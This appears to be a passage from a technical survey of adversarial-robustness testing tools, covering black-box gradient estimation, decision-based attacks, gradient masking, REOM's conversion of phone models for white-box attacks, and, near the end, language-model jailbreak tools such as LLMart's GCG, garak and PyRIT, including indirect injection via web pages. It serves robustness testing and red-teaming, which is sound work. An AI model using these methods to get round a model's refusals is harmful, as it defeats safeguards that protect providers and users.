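TextAttack can test a model from almost any framework because most of its attacks need only predictions. The same approach works on images and tables, though it usually takes many more queries. SecML, a library from the University of Cagliari, is designed so that a tester can switch from gradients to queries without rewriting the attack. With Microsoft's Counterfit, a command-line tool, the user supplies little more than a function that returns predictions.

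### SecML's separation of problem and solver

An attack consists of an optimisation problem and a solver. The problem defines what to minimise, such as the score of the correct class, and how far the input may move. The solver determines which inputs to try. *secml* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) puts the two in separate parts of the code, so a tester can turn a white-box attack into a black-box one by replacing a solver that uses gradients with one that uses only the model's outputs.

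The two-input classifier with weights (2, −1) gives the input (0.4, 0.5) a score of 0.3, and the attack must push that score below zero without moving either element by more than 0.15. A gradient solver uses the gradient to reach (0.25, 0.65), where the score is −0.15. A gradient-free solver could instead query the four corners of the allowed region, get scores of 0.75, 0.45, 0.15 and −0.15, and pick the same point. But a small colour photograph has 3,072 elements, and so 2³⁰⁷² corners, so a practical gradient-free solver needs a better way to search.

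SecML offered little choice of gradient-free solvers. The paper lists two solvers in the library's optimisation package, both forms of PGD. A tester could get a gradient-free attack, SPSA, from CleverHans. It is one of eleven CleverHans attacks that Demontis and Pintor import in the source code of *c_attack_evasion_cleverhans*.

### CleverHans attacks on PyTorch models

CleverHans 2.1.0 could attack only models that were part of a TensorFlow graph. SecML gets round this by disguising a PyTorch model as a TensorFlow operation. The code, which Demontis, in *CModelCleverhans*, wrote for this purpose, works as follows:

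1. TensorFlow passes the input to the operation as a NumPy array.
2. The operation runs the PyTorch model and returns its scores.
3. CleverHans computes its loss from the scores and requests the input gradient.
4. TensorFlow works backward from the loss to the scores, where its own record of the computation ends.
5. A gradient function that SecML has registered with TensorFlow gets the rest of the gradient from PyTorch.

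The registered function restores the gradient that TensorFlow would otherwise lose. A later version of the paper *secml* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2019) reports that attacks from both CleverHans and Foolbox run on PyTorch and scikit-learn models.

The method is slow because the gradient function handles one input at a time. If the loss depends on the scores of several classes, the function also computes a separate gradient for each class and adds them up. For a model with 1,000 classes, one PGD step can take 1,000 backward passes. The first version of Foolbox needed only one pass, because its `backward` method gave the framework the derivatives for all the classes together.

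These are still white-box attacks. In SecML's tutorial on a small PyTorch network, the CleverHans version of FGSM used one gradient, PGD used 50 and the Carlini & Wagner attack used 46. The wrapper also has a prediction counter, but it returns the number of gradients, so a tester who ran SPSA, which uses no gradients, would apparently get a count of zero.

### SecML-Torch

SecML's successor, SecML-Torch, supports only PyTorch models. According to its documentation, testers can still change the loss, the optimiser and the limits on the perturbation. The library has its own versions of PGD and two minimum-norm attacks, FMN and DDN, all of which use gradients. It also has two attacks on training data. Other evasion attacks come from Foolbox and Adversarial Library, a collection of PyTorch attacks.

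In SecML-Torch's tutorial on PGD, the native and Adversarial Library versions of the attack made the model label all five test images "dog", as intended. The Foolbox version, with the same nominal settings, succeeded on only one. Five images are too few to rank the libraries, but a gap that large suggests the settings don't mean the same thing in each version or one of the wrappers has a bug.

### Counterfit

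Microsoft released Counterfit in May 2021. It began as a set of scripts for attacking particular models inside the company and grew into a general tool. Microsoft had surveyed 28 organisations and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. Counterfit's commands resemble those of Metasploit, a program that security testers already use to break into ordinary software. Its attacks came from ART and TextAttack.

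To attack a model, the user writes a short class called a target. Embrace The Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI* has an example for a Keras model that recognises huskies. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```python
# Counterfit's first version, simplified
class HuskyAI(ArtTarget):
    model_data_type = "image"
    model_input_shape = (128, 128, 3)
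    model_output_classes = ["husky", "not_husky"]

    def __init__(self):
        self.X = load_images()    # images to attack

    def __call__(self, x):
        return get_scores(x)      # local model or web service
```

`get_scores` can call a model in any framework, or send the image to a web service and return the reply. The user then chooses an attack, changes its settings if necessary and types `run`. With its default settings, the HopSkipJump attack made the model label an image of a plush rabbit as a husky, but the changes to the image were plainly visible.

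Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) announced an expanded version of Counterfit that December. The new version added attacks that use a model's internals, attacks that copy a model or extract information from it, and ordinary image edits from the AugLy library. Counterfit's README now lists 50 image attacks, but 31 of them are such edits, including blurring, cropping and adding an emoji. These edits test whether a model can cope with altered pictures, but don't search for a small change that fools it. The list also includes DeepFool and PGD, which need gradients and so won't run on a target that has only a prediction function.

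Counterfit therefore removes framework lock-in only for attacks that use just the model's outputs, and those attacks never depended on the framework. Its README specifies Python 3.8, which no longer gets security updates.

### Finite differences

The simplest way to get a gradient from scores is to change one element of the input at a time. The slope for element i is approximately

(f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

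where f is the score, h is a small step and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. This is a central difference, and it takes two queries per element:

| Colour image | Elements | Queries for one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 6,144 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 301,056 |
| 299×299 | 268,203 | 536,406 |

Forty steps of PGD on the smallest of these images would take 245,760 queries. The largest image is the size that Inception-v3 takes as input. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) attacks that classifier and puts the time for each prediction at tens of milliseconds. At 20 milliseconds per prediction, a single gradient for the largest image would take about three hours.

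Their attack estimates the gradient for a small batch of pixels at a time instead of computing all of it. It changes those pixels and then moves on to another batch, starting with the pixels that seem to matter most. Chen and colleagues found it about as effective as the white-box Carlini & Wagner attack.

### Random directions

An attack can also change every element at once. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned into an adversarial attack, draws a random direction v whose elements are all +1 or −1. It then estimates the gradient as

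g = v · (f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h

The attack averages n of these estimates, using 2n queries, then takes a step and projects the result back into the budget. The number of queries per step doesn't depend on the size of the image.

On the two-input classifier, the direction (1, 1) gives a slope of 2 − 1 = 1 and an estimate of (1, 1), which has the wrong sign for the second input. The direction (1, −1) gives a slope of 3 and an estimate of (3, −3). Their average is (2, −1), the exact gradient. The errors cancel because the two directions are perpendicular. With thousands of elements and only a few dozen directions, most of the error remains.

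The amount of error is easy to work out if the loss is linear and equally steep in every element. With D elements, the random error in each slope is about √((D − 1)/n) times the slope itself. For a 32×32 colour image and 50 directions, that is nearly eight times the slope, so the estimate gets the sign of each element right only about 55% of the time. An FGSM step that uses these signs still raises the loss, because slightly more elements move the right way than the wrong way. Compared with a step that uses the exact gradient, it raises the loss by the following amounts:

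| Queries | 32×32 image | 224×224 image |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 4.6% |
| 6,144 | 68% | 11% |
| 301,056 | 100% | 68% |

Random directions are therefore a poor way to get an accurate gradient. On the small image, central differences give the exact gradient with 6,144 queries, while random directions reach only 68% with the same number. Random directions save queries when a less accurate gradient is enough. Ten steps of 100 queries each can raise the loss about as much as one exact step, with a sixth of the queries, provided the perturbation budget is large enough to allow for the wasted movement.

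A similar method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws its directions from a normal distribution. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) adapts it to services that return scores for only a few classes, or just a ranked list of labels. Uesato and colleagues also tried NES and concluded that the choice between such methods matters relatively little. Other score-based attacks don't estimate a gradient. Square Attack, for example, changes random squares of the image and keeps a change if it lowers the correct class's score.

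### Searching along the boundary

If the model returns only a label, a small change to the input usually has no visible effect on the output, so none of these estimates work. The label does change at the boundary between two classes, and decision-based attacks search there. HopSkipJump, the attack in the husky example, repeats three steps:

1. Starting from an input that the model gets wrong, it moves towards the original by repeatedly halving the distance, until it reaches the boundary.
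2. It queries random points around that spot. The directions that give a wrong label, minus those that give the right one, show roughly which way the boundary faces.
3. It steps in that direction, further into the region of wrong answers, and returns to step 1.

For the two-input classifier, suppose the attack starts from (0, 1), which gets the negative label. Repeatedly halving the interval between this point and the original input, (0.4, 0.5), leads to the boundary at about (0.308, 0.615), 0.148 from the original. Testing random points around that boundary point shows that wrong answers lie roughly in the direction (−2, 1). Each further round brings the attack closer to (0.28, 0.56), the boundary point nearest the original, 0.134 away.

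HopSkipJump uses more random points in each round, in proportion to the square root of the round number. With the defaults in the husky example, 100 points in the first round and 50 rounds, the attack needs about 24,000 queries for one image. At ten queries a second, it would take 40 minutes.

### Gradients from a substitute model

A transfer attack requires no queries to the target once the attacker has a suitable substitute model. Chen and colleagues describe the usual way to build one, which is to send inputs to the target and train the substitute on the target's outputs. The attacker can then run any white-box attack written for the substitute's framework.

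A transfer attack's success depends on how similar the substitute is to the target model. More queries improve an SPSA estimate, but more PGD steps on a poor substitute only make the input better at fooling the substitute. Uesato and colleagues tested one defended model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack, although a direct attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Training a good substitute can also take a lot of computing, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives models trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, as an example.

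### BlackboxBench

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 59 black-box attacks under common conditions, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and two sets of 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. For attacks that query the target, it recorded the success rate and the mean and median number of queries. A tester needs all three, because an attack that succeeds only on easy images can have a low query count.

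| Type of attack | Evaluations | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-based | 630 | CISA |
| Score-based | 988 | MCG |
| Transfer | 13,332 | SIA (untargeted), Bayesian Attack (targeted) |

Each evaluation is one attack with one setting against one model. CISA and MCG both use a substitute model to choose their queries, so they need fewer of them. The strongest black-box attacks therefore still rely on gradients, though from a model the tester controls. Among score-based attacks without a substitute model, Square Attack was the best random-search method and SignHunter was the best gradient-estimation method.

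The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on the type of output the target returns. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that strong score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while decision-based ones need thousands. Zheng and colleagues found that the newer classifiers ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were harder to fool with queries than ResNet-50, and that images far from the decision boundary took more queries with every attack they used.

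They also combined transfer attacks in 98 pairs. The best pair, SIA with a method that averages the outputs of several substitutes, fooled the target models 78.5% of the time on average. Transfer attacks worked better between models with the same kind of training, so the rate would probably be lower against a target trained to resist attacks.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six of BlackboxBench's score-based attacks to work inside an image generator. In a simplified example with three classes, a transfer attack fooled the target in 29% of runs and a score-based attack in 10%. This doesn't show that transfer attacks are generally better, because the score-based attack had only eight queries per step and the generator kept pulling each sample back towards its original class.

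### Gradient masking

Black-box attacks are also useful to testers who have the model's weights, because some defences make the gradient zero, tiny or random without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and it can make PGD fail on a model that is easy to fool.

Suppose a defence rounds both inputs of the two-input classifier to the nearest 0.25. The input (0.4, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.5. The rounding makes the gradient zero, so PGD fails, but SPSA with h = 0.15 can still find a direction to follow. Along (1, −1), it queries (0.55, 0.35) and (0.25, 0.65), which round to (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) and score 0.75 and −0.25. The second query is already an adversarial example. But with h = 0.01, all the queries would round to (0.5, 0.5), and SPSA would fail too. A tester who suspects masking should therefore try several values of h.

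Uesato and colleagues retested five published defences. They used PGD where the gradients were informative and SPSA where they weren't, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet:

| Defence | Accuracy in original tests | Accuracy in retest |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 75% | below 10% |
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 47% | below 47% |
| High-level guided denoiser (ImageNet) | 75% | 0% |
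| Randomised defence (ImageNet) | 36% | below 1% |
| Non-differentiable defence (ImageNet) | 15% | 0% |

Only adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues' method, kept most of its measured accuracy. The original figures in the table differ slightly from the published ones because Uesato and colleagues tested all the defences under the same conditions.

A tester can check for gradient masking by running one attack that uses the model's exact gradients and one that doesn't. The first should nearly always do better, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats a worse result as strong evidence of masking. The paper recommends comparing results on individual images as well as averages, since masking may affect only some images.

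*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) includes such a check. As expected, the model's accuracy was lower under PGD (61.1%) than under SPSA (64.9%), and SPSA rarely beat PGD on any single image. The check used 40 SPSA steps with a batch of 8,192 per step, so an image that was never misclassified required more than 300,000 predictions. That is feasible on the tester's own hardware but hardly practical against a web service.

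### What a failed black-box test shows

A successful attack produces an input that anyone can check with one prediction. A failed attack proves much less, because any attack gives only a lower bound on the model's true risk, as Uesato and colleagues point out. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts a score-based attack as failed once it has used up its query budget, so a model that takes 1,500 queries to fool will pass a test that allows 1,000.

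Sometimes an attack stops before it begins searching for a small perturbation. In an example that Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing arm, published with Counterfit 1.1.0, HopSkipJump looked for a random image that a satellite-photo classifier would misclassify. It found none and stopped after five seconds. Counterfit then printed "success: Attack completed", which meant only that the program had finished. A tester who read only that last line could wrongly conclude that the model had withstood an attack. Starting from a real photograph of another class would probably have solved the problem.

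Randomness in the model's replies can also make the search fail. If a service multiplies its scores by a new random positive number before each reply, the label never changes, but a finite difference can be badly wrong. For the first input of the two-input classifier, true scores of 0.28 and 0.32 give the correct slope of 2. If the service multiplies the first by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, the attacker receives 0.42 and 0.16 and computes a slope of −13. An attack that uses only labels would be unaffected, so the tester should run one of those too.

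A provider may also block the account. Decision-based attacks can send tens of thousands of nearly identical inputs, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection* notes, and a provider that compares each query with earlier ones may recognise the pattern. This defence protects the service against that attack but doesn't make the model more robust, so an attacker with a good substitute model could still fool it with a single query.

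The value of a failed attack as evidence therefore depends on who might attack the model. If a service returns only labels and limits each user to 1,000 queries, the failure of several well-configured attacks within that limit is useful evidence that the model can resist attacks from ordinary users. The same result is poor evidence if anyone can download the model's weights, because an attacker can use them to compute exact gradients. Testing such a model also requires a white-box attack, even if the tester has to write a wrapper or rebuild the model in another framework.

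## REOM: converting phone models so that gradients can be computed

Many phone apps contain a machine-learning model, usually in the TensorFlow Lite format, which Google has renamed LiteRT. *THEMIS* (2025) estimates that nearly half of recent apps with deep learning use it. The model file holds the model's structure and all its weights, and anyone who installs the app can usually unpack it. But the software that runs the file can only make predictions and has no command for computing gradients, so a tester who can read every weight still can't run PGD.

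Earlier researchers used substitute models to avoid this problem. *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) reports finding 267 TensorFlow Lite models in 62,822 Android apps and attacking ten of the models. The attacks worked on all ten, but only 23% of the adversarial examples succeeded. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to rebuild the phone model itself in PyTorch, using a tool called REOM (Reverse Engineering framework for On-device Models).

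### From TensorFlow Lite to PyTorch

The conversion uses ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format for moving models between frameworks. An ONNX file describes a model as a graph of standard operators, such as matrix multiplication. An existing program, tf2onnx, converts the TensorFlow Lite file to ONNX. Another, onnx2pytorch, uses a list of rules to replace each ONNX operator with PyTorch code. If both steps work, the result is an ordinary PyTorch model whose gradients PyTorch can compute.

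The two conversion steps rarely both work with existing converters. Zhou and colleagues searched 173,905 Android apps from Google Play, found TensorFlow Lite code in 674 of them and extracted 244 models. Existing converters converted only 16 of these models. REOM, which repairs the ONNX file from the first step before starting the second, converted 226, or 92.6%.

The errors fell into three categories. In a compatibility error, the ONNX graph has a structure that PyTorch code can't reproduce. In a "not implemented" error, the conversion rules don't cover an operator. In an input type error, the converter gives an operator its inputs in the wrong order or a setting outside the allowed range.

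| Error | Cause | Cases | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Extra steps for restoring stored weights | 156 | 156 |
| Not implemented | Operator has no differentiable version | 100 | 100 |
| Not implemented | Custom or outdated operator | 24 | 6 |
| Input type | Wrong input order or setting | 18 | 18 |

The paper gives the total as 289, but these counts add up to 298, so someone probably swapped two digits. One model can have several errors. All 18 models that REOM failed to convert had a custom or outdated operator.

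### Restoring an 8-bit weight

Most of the compatibility errors come from quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. The phone recovers an approximate value from each integer:

real value = (stored value − zero point) × scale

With a stored value of 200, a zero point of 128 and a scale of 0.02, the weight is (200 − 128) × 0.02 = 1.44. This example uses the older, unsigned form. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* now requires stored weights to be between −127 and 127 with a zero point of 0, so a current file would store 72 for the same weight.

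The converted ONNX file keeps the integer and adds a side branch that repeats this calculation whenever the model runs. PyTorch's layers need a weight that has already been calculated, so onnx2pytorch fails. REOM does the calculation once, stores 1.44 in the layer and deletes the branch. It does this only where the branch starts from fixed data and ends in a layer's weights, so it doesn't change calculations that depend on the image.

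The developer may have trained the model with a weight of 1.4437. REOM can't recover the digits after 1.44, but they aren't needed because the phone model also uses 1.44.

### Replacing operators that PyTorch can't differentiate

A quantised model usually also rounds the values that pass between its layers. The operator that does this divides a value by the scale, adds the zero point, clips the result to between 0 and 255 and converts it to an integer. REOM replaces this operator with a division, an addition and a clipping step, all of which PyTorch can differentiate.

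The replacement formula leaves out the rounding. With the same scale and zero point as before, a value of 0.513 becomes 153.65. A phone that rounds to the nearest integer stores 154 and later reads it back as 0.52, while the PyTorch copy continues with 0.513. Leaving out the rounding gives PGD a usable gradient, as BPDA does in AdverTorch. But unlike BPDA, REOM also leaves out the rounding when the model makes a prediction, so the copy's predictions can differ from the phone's.

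For a custom or outdated operator, REOM looks for a standard operator with a similar name. It swaps the two, runs the original and modified models on 100 random inputs, and accepts the replacement if the ℓ2 distance between their outputs is at most 0.1. In one case, it matched `TFL_L2_NORMALIZATION` with `LpNormalization`, ONNX's name for the same kind of operation.

This worked in 6 of 24 cases. A stricter threshold of 0.01 would have allowed two, and a threshold of 100 would have allowed all 24, but without assurance that the copies behaved like the originals. Even a threshold of 0.1 is loose for a classifier, because if a model's probabilities for two classes change from (0.53, 0.47) to (0.47, 0.53), the outputs move by only 0.085 but the predicted label changes.

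### How closely the copies matched

Zhou and colleagues compared each converted model with its original on 100 random inputs and divided the average difference by the range of the output. The result was below 0.001 for most models but reached 0.08 for some. The researchers warn that above 0.1 a copy may be too different to support a white-box attack. They estimated the range from the outputs they observed. Too small a range would overstate the difference, although the researchers worried that their estimate might understate it.

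For nine image classifiers with public test data, the copy's accuracy was usually within half a percentage point of the original's. The largest gap was 1.36 points, for a model that recognises cassava plant diseases.

Rounding typically caused differences of 0.001 to 0.01, and resizing operators caused differences of up to 0.05 because frameworks fill in new pixels in different ways. To stretch a row of two pixels, 0 and 1, to four pixels, one method copies the nearest pixel and gives 0, 0, 1, 1. Another interpolates and gives 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1. If PyTorch lacks the method that the phone uses, REOM substitutes another. This also changes the gradient, because each new pixel depends on one old pixel with copying, while the middle two depend on both old pixels with interpolation.

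### What the jump from 10% to 89% covers

In the paper's main result, REOM raised the fooling rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack makes the model misclassify, from 10.23% to 89.03%, with a perturbation 100 times smaller. Both rates come from one model, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, under one attack, untargeted PGD. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, repeats them as if they applied to REOM in general.

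Zhou and colleagues tested nine models, which they chose because large public datasets existed for them. They used 848 images for the fruit model and 10,000 for each of the others. They ran PGD and the basic iterative method for 400 steps on the PyTorch copy, then tried the results on the original TensorFlow Lite model. For comparison, they attacked the same originals through substitutes, which were similar public models that they had trained further for each task. The two attacks gave almost identical results. These are the fooling rates for untargeted PGD, with the ℓ2 size of the perturbation in the headings:

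| Model | REOM, 0.01 | Substitute, 1.0 | REOM, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.03% | 10.23% | 99.65% |
| Plant | 72.31% | 41.40% | 99.92% |
| Cassava disease | 57.97% | 30.86% | 99.87% |
| Bird | 56.00% | 27.72% | 99.49% |
| Insect | 41.82% | 23.89% | 96.27% |
| Fruit | 2.90% | 4.02% | 99.55% |
| Skin cancer | 1.91% | 3.02% | 100.00% |
| Plant disease | 0.80% | 1.96% | 100.00% |
| Sign language | 0.60% | 12.42% | 100.00% |
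| Average | 35.9% | 17.3% | 99.4% |

For four of the nine models, REOM with the small perturbation did worse than the substitute with the large one. When both attacks had the same budget, which is a fairer comparison, REOM did better every time. At a budget of 1.0, it fooled the models on at least 96% of images, while the substitutes never got above 42%. These results are much better evidence for REOM than the headline figures.

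Targeted attacks needed the larger budget. On the ImageNet model, targeted PGD succeeded on 3.97% of images with a budget of 0.01 and 98.41% with a budget of 1.0. The fruit model's targeted success rate fell from 2.90% to 1.61% when the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.1. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the attack at 0.1 must have missed some adversarial examples.

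A perturbation of 0.01 may also be too small to work outside the experiment. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image is 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 distance of 0.01, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.000026, less than a hundredth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. Saving the image in that format, or giving it to a phone model that takes 8-bit input, would erase the perturbation.

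### Failures in ONNX conversion

REOM relies on converters that have faults. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) studied 200 resolved bug reports, half from tf2onnx and half from PyTorch's own ONNX exporter, and traced 74% of them to the stage that replaces one operator with another. The conversion crashed in 56% of the reports and produced a model that gave wrong outputs in 33%. Wrong models are more dangerous for a tester than crashes because there may be no error message.

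Bug reports don't show how often conversion fails, so Jajal and colleagues also converted thousands of models. Only about 1% of the real models gave different outputs afterwards, compared with 9% of artificial models built from random combinations of operators. Individual operators didn't predict which models' outputs would change, but 312 of the 320 artificial models whose outputs changed contained a sequence of operators that never appeared in a correctly converted one. Checking that the converter supports every operator therefore isn't enough to tell a tester that a conversion is safe. The study covered only conversion into ONNX, but REOM also has to convert out of it.

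Matching predictions on ordinary images are not enough either. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports attacks on models before and after conversion. Adversarial examples made on the original models fooled the ONNX versions about as often. With Core ML, Apple's format, FGSM's success rate against two Keras models rose from 46% and 43% to 90% and 89%. One of them, the small digit classifier LeNet-5, gave the same label as its Core ML version on every ordinary test image but a different label on 92% of the FGSM images. A gap that large may come from a mistake in how the altered images reached the converted model, so it's weak evidence that Core ML makes models less robust, but it does show that a comparison on clean images can miss a serious problem.

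### Equal accuracy, different answers

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) measured how often conversion changes individual predictions. Rane converted four image classifiers and a sentiment model from PyTorch with four widely used tools, including LiteRT. In all 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic, the converted model gave the same label as the original on every input (7,854 images for each classifier and 1,938 sentences for the sentiment model).

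The 8-bit conversions were less faithful. Some lost so much accuracy that any test would show it. Four conversions of image classifiers kept their accuracy within a percentage point but changed 2.42% to 4.07% of the predicted labels. One of these, a ResNet-50 converted for ONNX Runtime, corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and made 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. The nearly equal accuracies that Zhou and colleagues found could hide the same kind of disagreement.

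Rane recommends comparing labels on the 200 inputs for which the source model's two highest probabilities are closest. This check caught all 46 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of labels and flagged none of the 35 exact ones. With LiteRT's 8-bit ResNet-50, the label changed for 51 of these 200 inputs, compared with 10 of 200 random images. Someone using REOM could select these inputs with the PyTorch copy and then run them through the phone model.

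Even the phone model may give different answers on different phones. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit ONNX file on several processors. Two processors agreed on all 1,000 test images when they used the same integer routines, but on only 958 to 965 when they didn't. The 32-bit version gave the same answers on all of the processors. The problem doesn't affect every model. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports byte-identical outputs from a small 8-bit network on four ARM devices. A tester should still use the kind of phone that the app's users have.

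### Is an 8-bit model harder to attack?

Quantisation can cause gradient masking. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier test in which ZOO lowered a 32-bit image classifier's accuracy by 63.6 percentage points but did not lower the 8-bit version's. Rounding probably erased the tiny changes to the input that ZOO relies on.

Huckelberry and colleagues then trained a substitute model on 50,000 labels from an 8-bit model of the same design. PGD examples made on the substitute cut the 8-bit model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, so the model had been vulnerable all along. In the earlier test, the Boundary Attack had cut accuracy by 81 percentage points. The tests used different perturbation sizes, so the figures can't be used to rank the attacks.

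A tester who has the developer's original model can simulate the quantisation in a differentiable framework instead of reversing it. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, did this for two networks that identify imagined movements from brain signals. They ran PGD on simulated 8-bit models and checked the results on real 8-bit models on a small NVIDIA computer. The simulated and real models gave the same label for 95% to 98% of inputs, both clean and adversarial. Quantisation gave no protection; under the same attack, one network's accuracy was 22.8% at full precision and 22.6% in simulated 8-bit form.

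Attacks made on the full-precision models also worked nearly as well against the 8-bit versions as attacks made directly on those versions. This supports ignoring rounding, as REOM does, though only for two small networks and one dataset.

### Hiding the model

Zhou and colleagues suggest several ways to stop tools like theirs. Developers can use custom operators, which caused all 18 of REOM's failures. They can split a model into several files, so that an attacker has to work out from the app's code how the parts fit together. They can also replace operator names with random strings and ship a modified TensorFlow Lite library that can read them. Splitting makes the model slower, and renaming takes extra time and memory.

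Later researchers have gone further. *DynaMO* (2024) describes a way to disguise the operators themselves, and *Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024) replaces the model file with generated program code. The second paper points out that disguising a model doesn't stop black-box attacks. These defences make the weights harder to steal, but the model is still vulnerable to adversarial examples. They also hinder independent testers, so developers should run white-box tests before they disguise the model.

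An attacker who has converted a model still has to get the altered input into someone else's phone. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider this a major practical obstacle in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone models, because users normally control what their cameras and apps take in. REOM's fooling rates measure how fragile the models are without estimating how likely a real attack is.

### Checking the result on the original

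An adversarial example found on a converted model counts only if it also fools the original. Zhou and colleagues checked this, so their fooling rates are for the TensorFlow Lite models, not the PyTorch copies.

The check matters most for minimum-norm attacks, which stop just past the decision boundary, where small conversion errors can change the label. Suppose the two-input classifier with weights (2, −1) runs on a phone that rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 0.035, and the PyTorch copy doesn't round. Starting from (0.4, 0.5), an attack on the copy stops at (0.298, 0.602), where the copy's score is −0.006 and its label has changed. The phone rounds this input to (0.315, 0.595), which scores 0.035, so it still classifies the input correctly. If the attack continues to (0.25, 0.65), the phone's score is −0.175 and both models misclassify the input.

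The tester should run the check through the app's own image processing where possible, because the app may resize or rescale a photograph before the model receives it. Huang and colleagues describe a newer tool, TIM, that recovers this image-processing code from the app along with a differentiable copy of the model. If the attack fails on the original phone model, the copy may be a poor match, so the tester should try a black-box attack on the original before concluding that it is robust.

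## Language-model tools: gradients for open weights, prompts for hosted models

Most of TextAttack's recipes target models that sort text into classes. Large language models write replies, and their developers train them to refuse some requests. Testers therefore look mainly for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an answer when the model should have refused. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble an ordinary prompt, so there is no ε to report. In *AdversariaLLM*, Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) instead compare attacks by the queries, time and computation they use.

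Attack tools for language models have split into groups by the access they need. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can compute gradients. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers and usually returns only text.

### LLMart

Intel Labs' LLMart requires access to a model's weights. Cornelius explains in *LLMart* that the tool's attacks are standard PyTorch optimisers, which normally adjust a model's weights during training. To test a new model, the user enters its identifier from the Hugging Face hub, a public collection of models, and LLMart loads it without new code. LLMart needs no model wrapper because it supports only PyTorch.

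Its main attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Like HotFlip, GCG uses the gradient to estimate the effect of swapping tokens. It looks for swaps that make a chosen reply more likely, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the best one. Running the model on these candidates takes most of the computation. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used 250 steps with 512 candidates each, or 128,000 candidates for one attack.

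LLMart spreads the candidates over several devices. Cornelius reports that the speed rises almost in proportion to the number of devices, and that eight devices complete 600 steps on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in under ten minutes.

LLMart measures success by the probability of the chosen reply. In Cornelius's example, the reply is the harmless phrase "Unicorn Alert!", followed by the token that ends the model's turn. A simple text comparison shows whether the attack worked. This test is narrow because a model can comply in different words, or begin with the chosen phrase and then refuse.

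### garak and PyRIT

NVIDIA's garak needs only text. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled it on Nmap, a program that explores a computer network by sending packets and analysing the responses. Garak's "probes" send prompts, up to thousands per run, and its "detectors" examine the replies. Garak calls the target a "generator", and garak's *Let’s build a generator!* shows how to add one. In simplified form:

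```python
# garak, simplified
class MyModel(Generator):
    """Interface to my model."""

    def _call_model(self, prompt, generations_this_call=1):
        return [ask_my_model(prompt)]    # a list of replies
```

Like the function in a Counterfit target, `ask_my_model` can call a model in any framework. It could also call a chatbot that contains no language model.

The base class in garak limits replies to 150 tokens by default. If a model opens with a long disclaimer and then complies, the detector may receive only the disclaimer, so a tester should report the limit along with the result.

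Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) began, like Counterfit, as a set of scripts. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) report in *PyRIT* that Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, had used the toolkit in more than 100 operations. PyRIT's targets accept text, images or audio, and they don't have to be models. For example, a target can put text on a web page that a model will read later.

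A PyRIT target has one main method, which takes a message and returns a message. PyRIT's *Prompt Targets* explains that attacks such as PAIR, which uses a second language model to revise its prompts, often also need a target whose conversation history they can edit. The generic web target doesn't provide this. PyRIT therefore distinguishes between targets by their abilities, much as ART does, but the ability here is an editable history.

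| | LLMart | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target must provide | Weights and gradients | Replies | Replies, and sometimes an editable history |
| Adding a target | Give a Hugging Face identifier | Write a class that calls it | Write a class that calls it |
| Measure of success | Probability of a chosen reply | Keywords or a classifier | Rules, a classifier or a language model |

Garak and PyRIT also include GCG, but against a hosted model it works only as a transfer attack, computed on an open-weight model. The white-box attacks that the security company Dreadnode added in October 2026 also require the user to supply a local open-weight model as a substitute for the hosted model, according to its *Release Notes* (2026).

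### Tokenizers and chat templates

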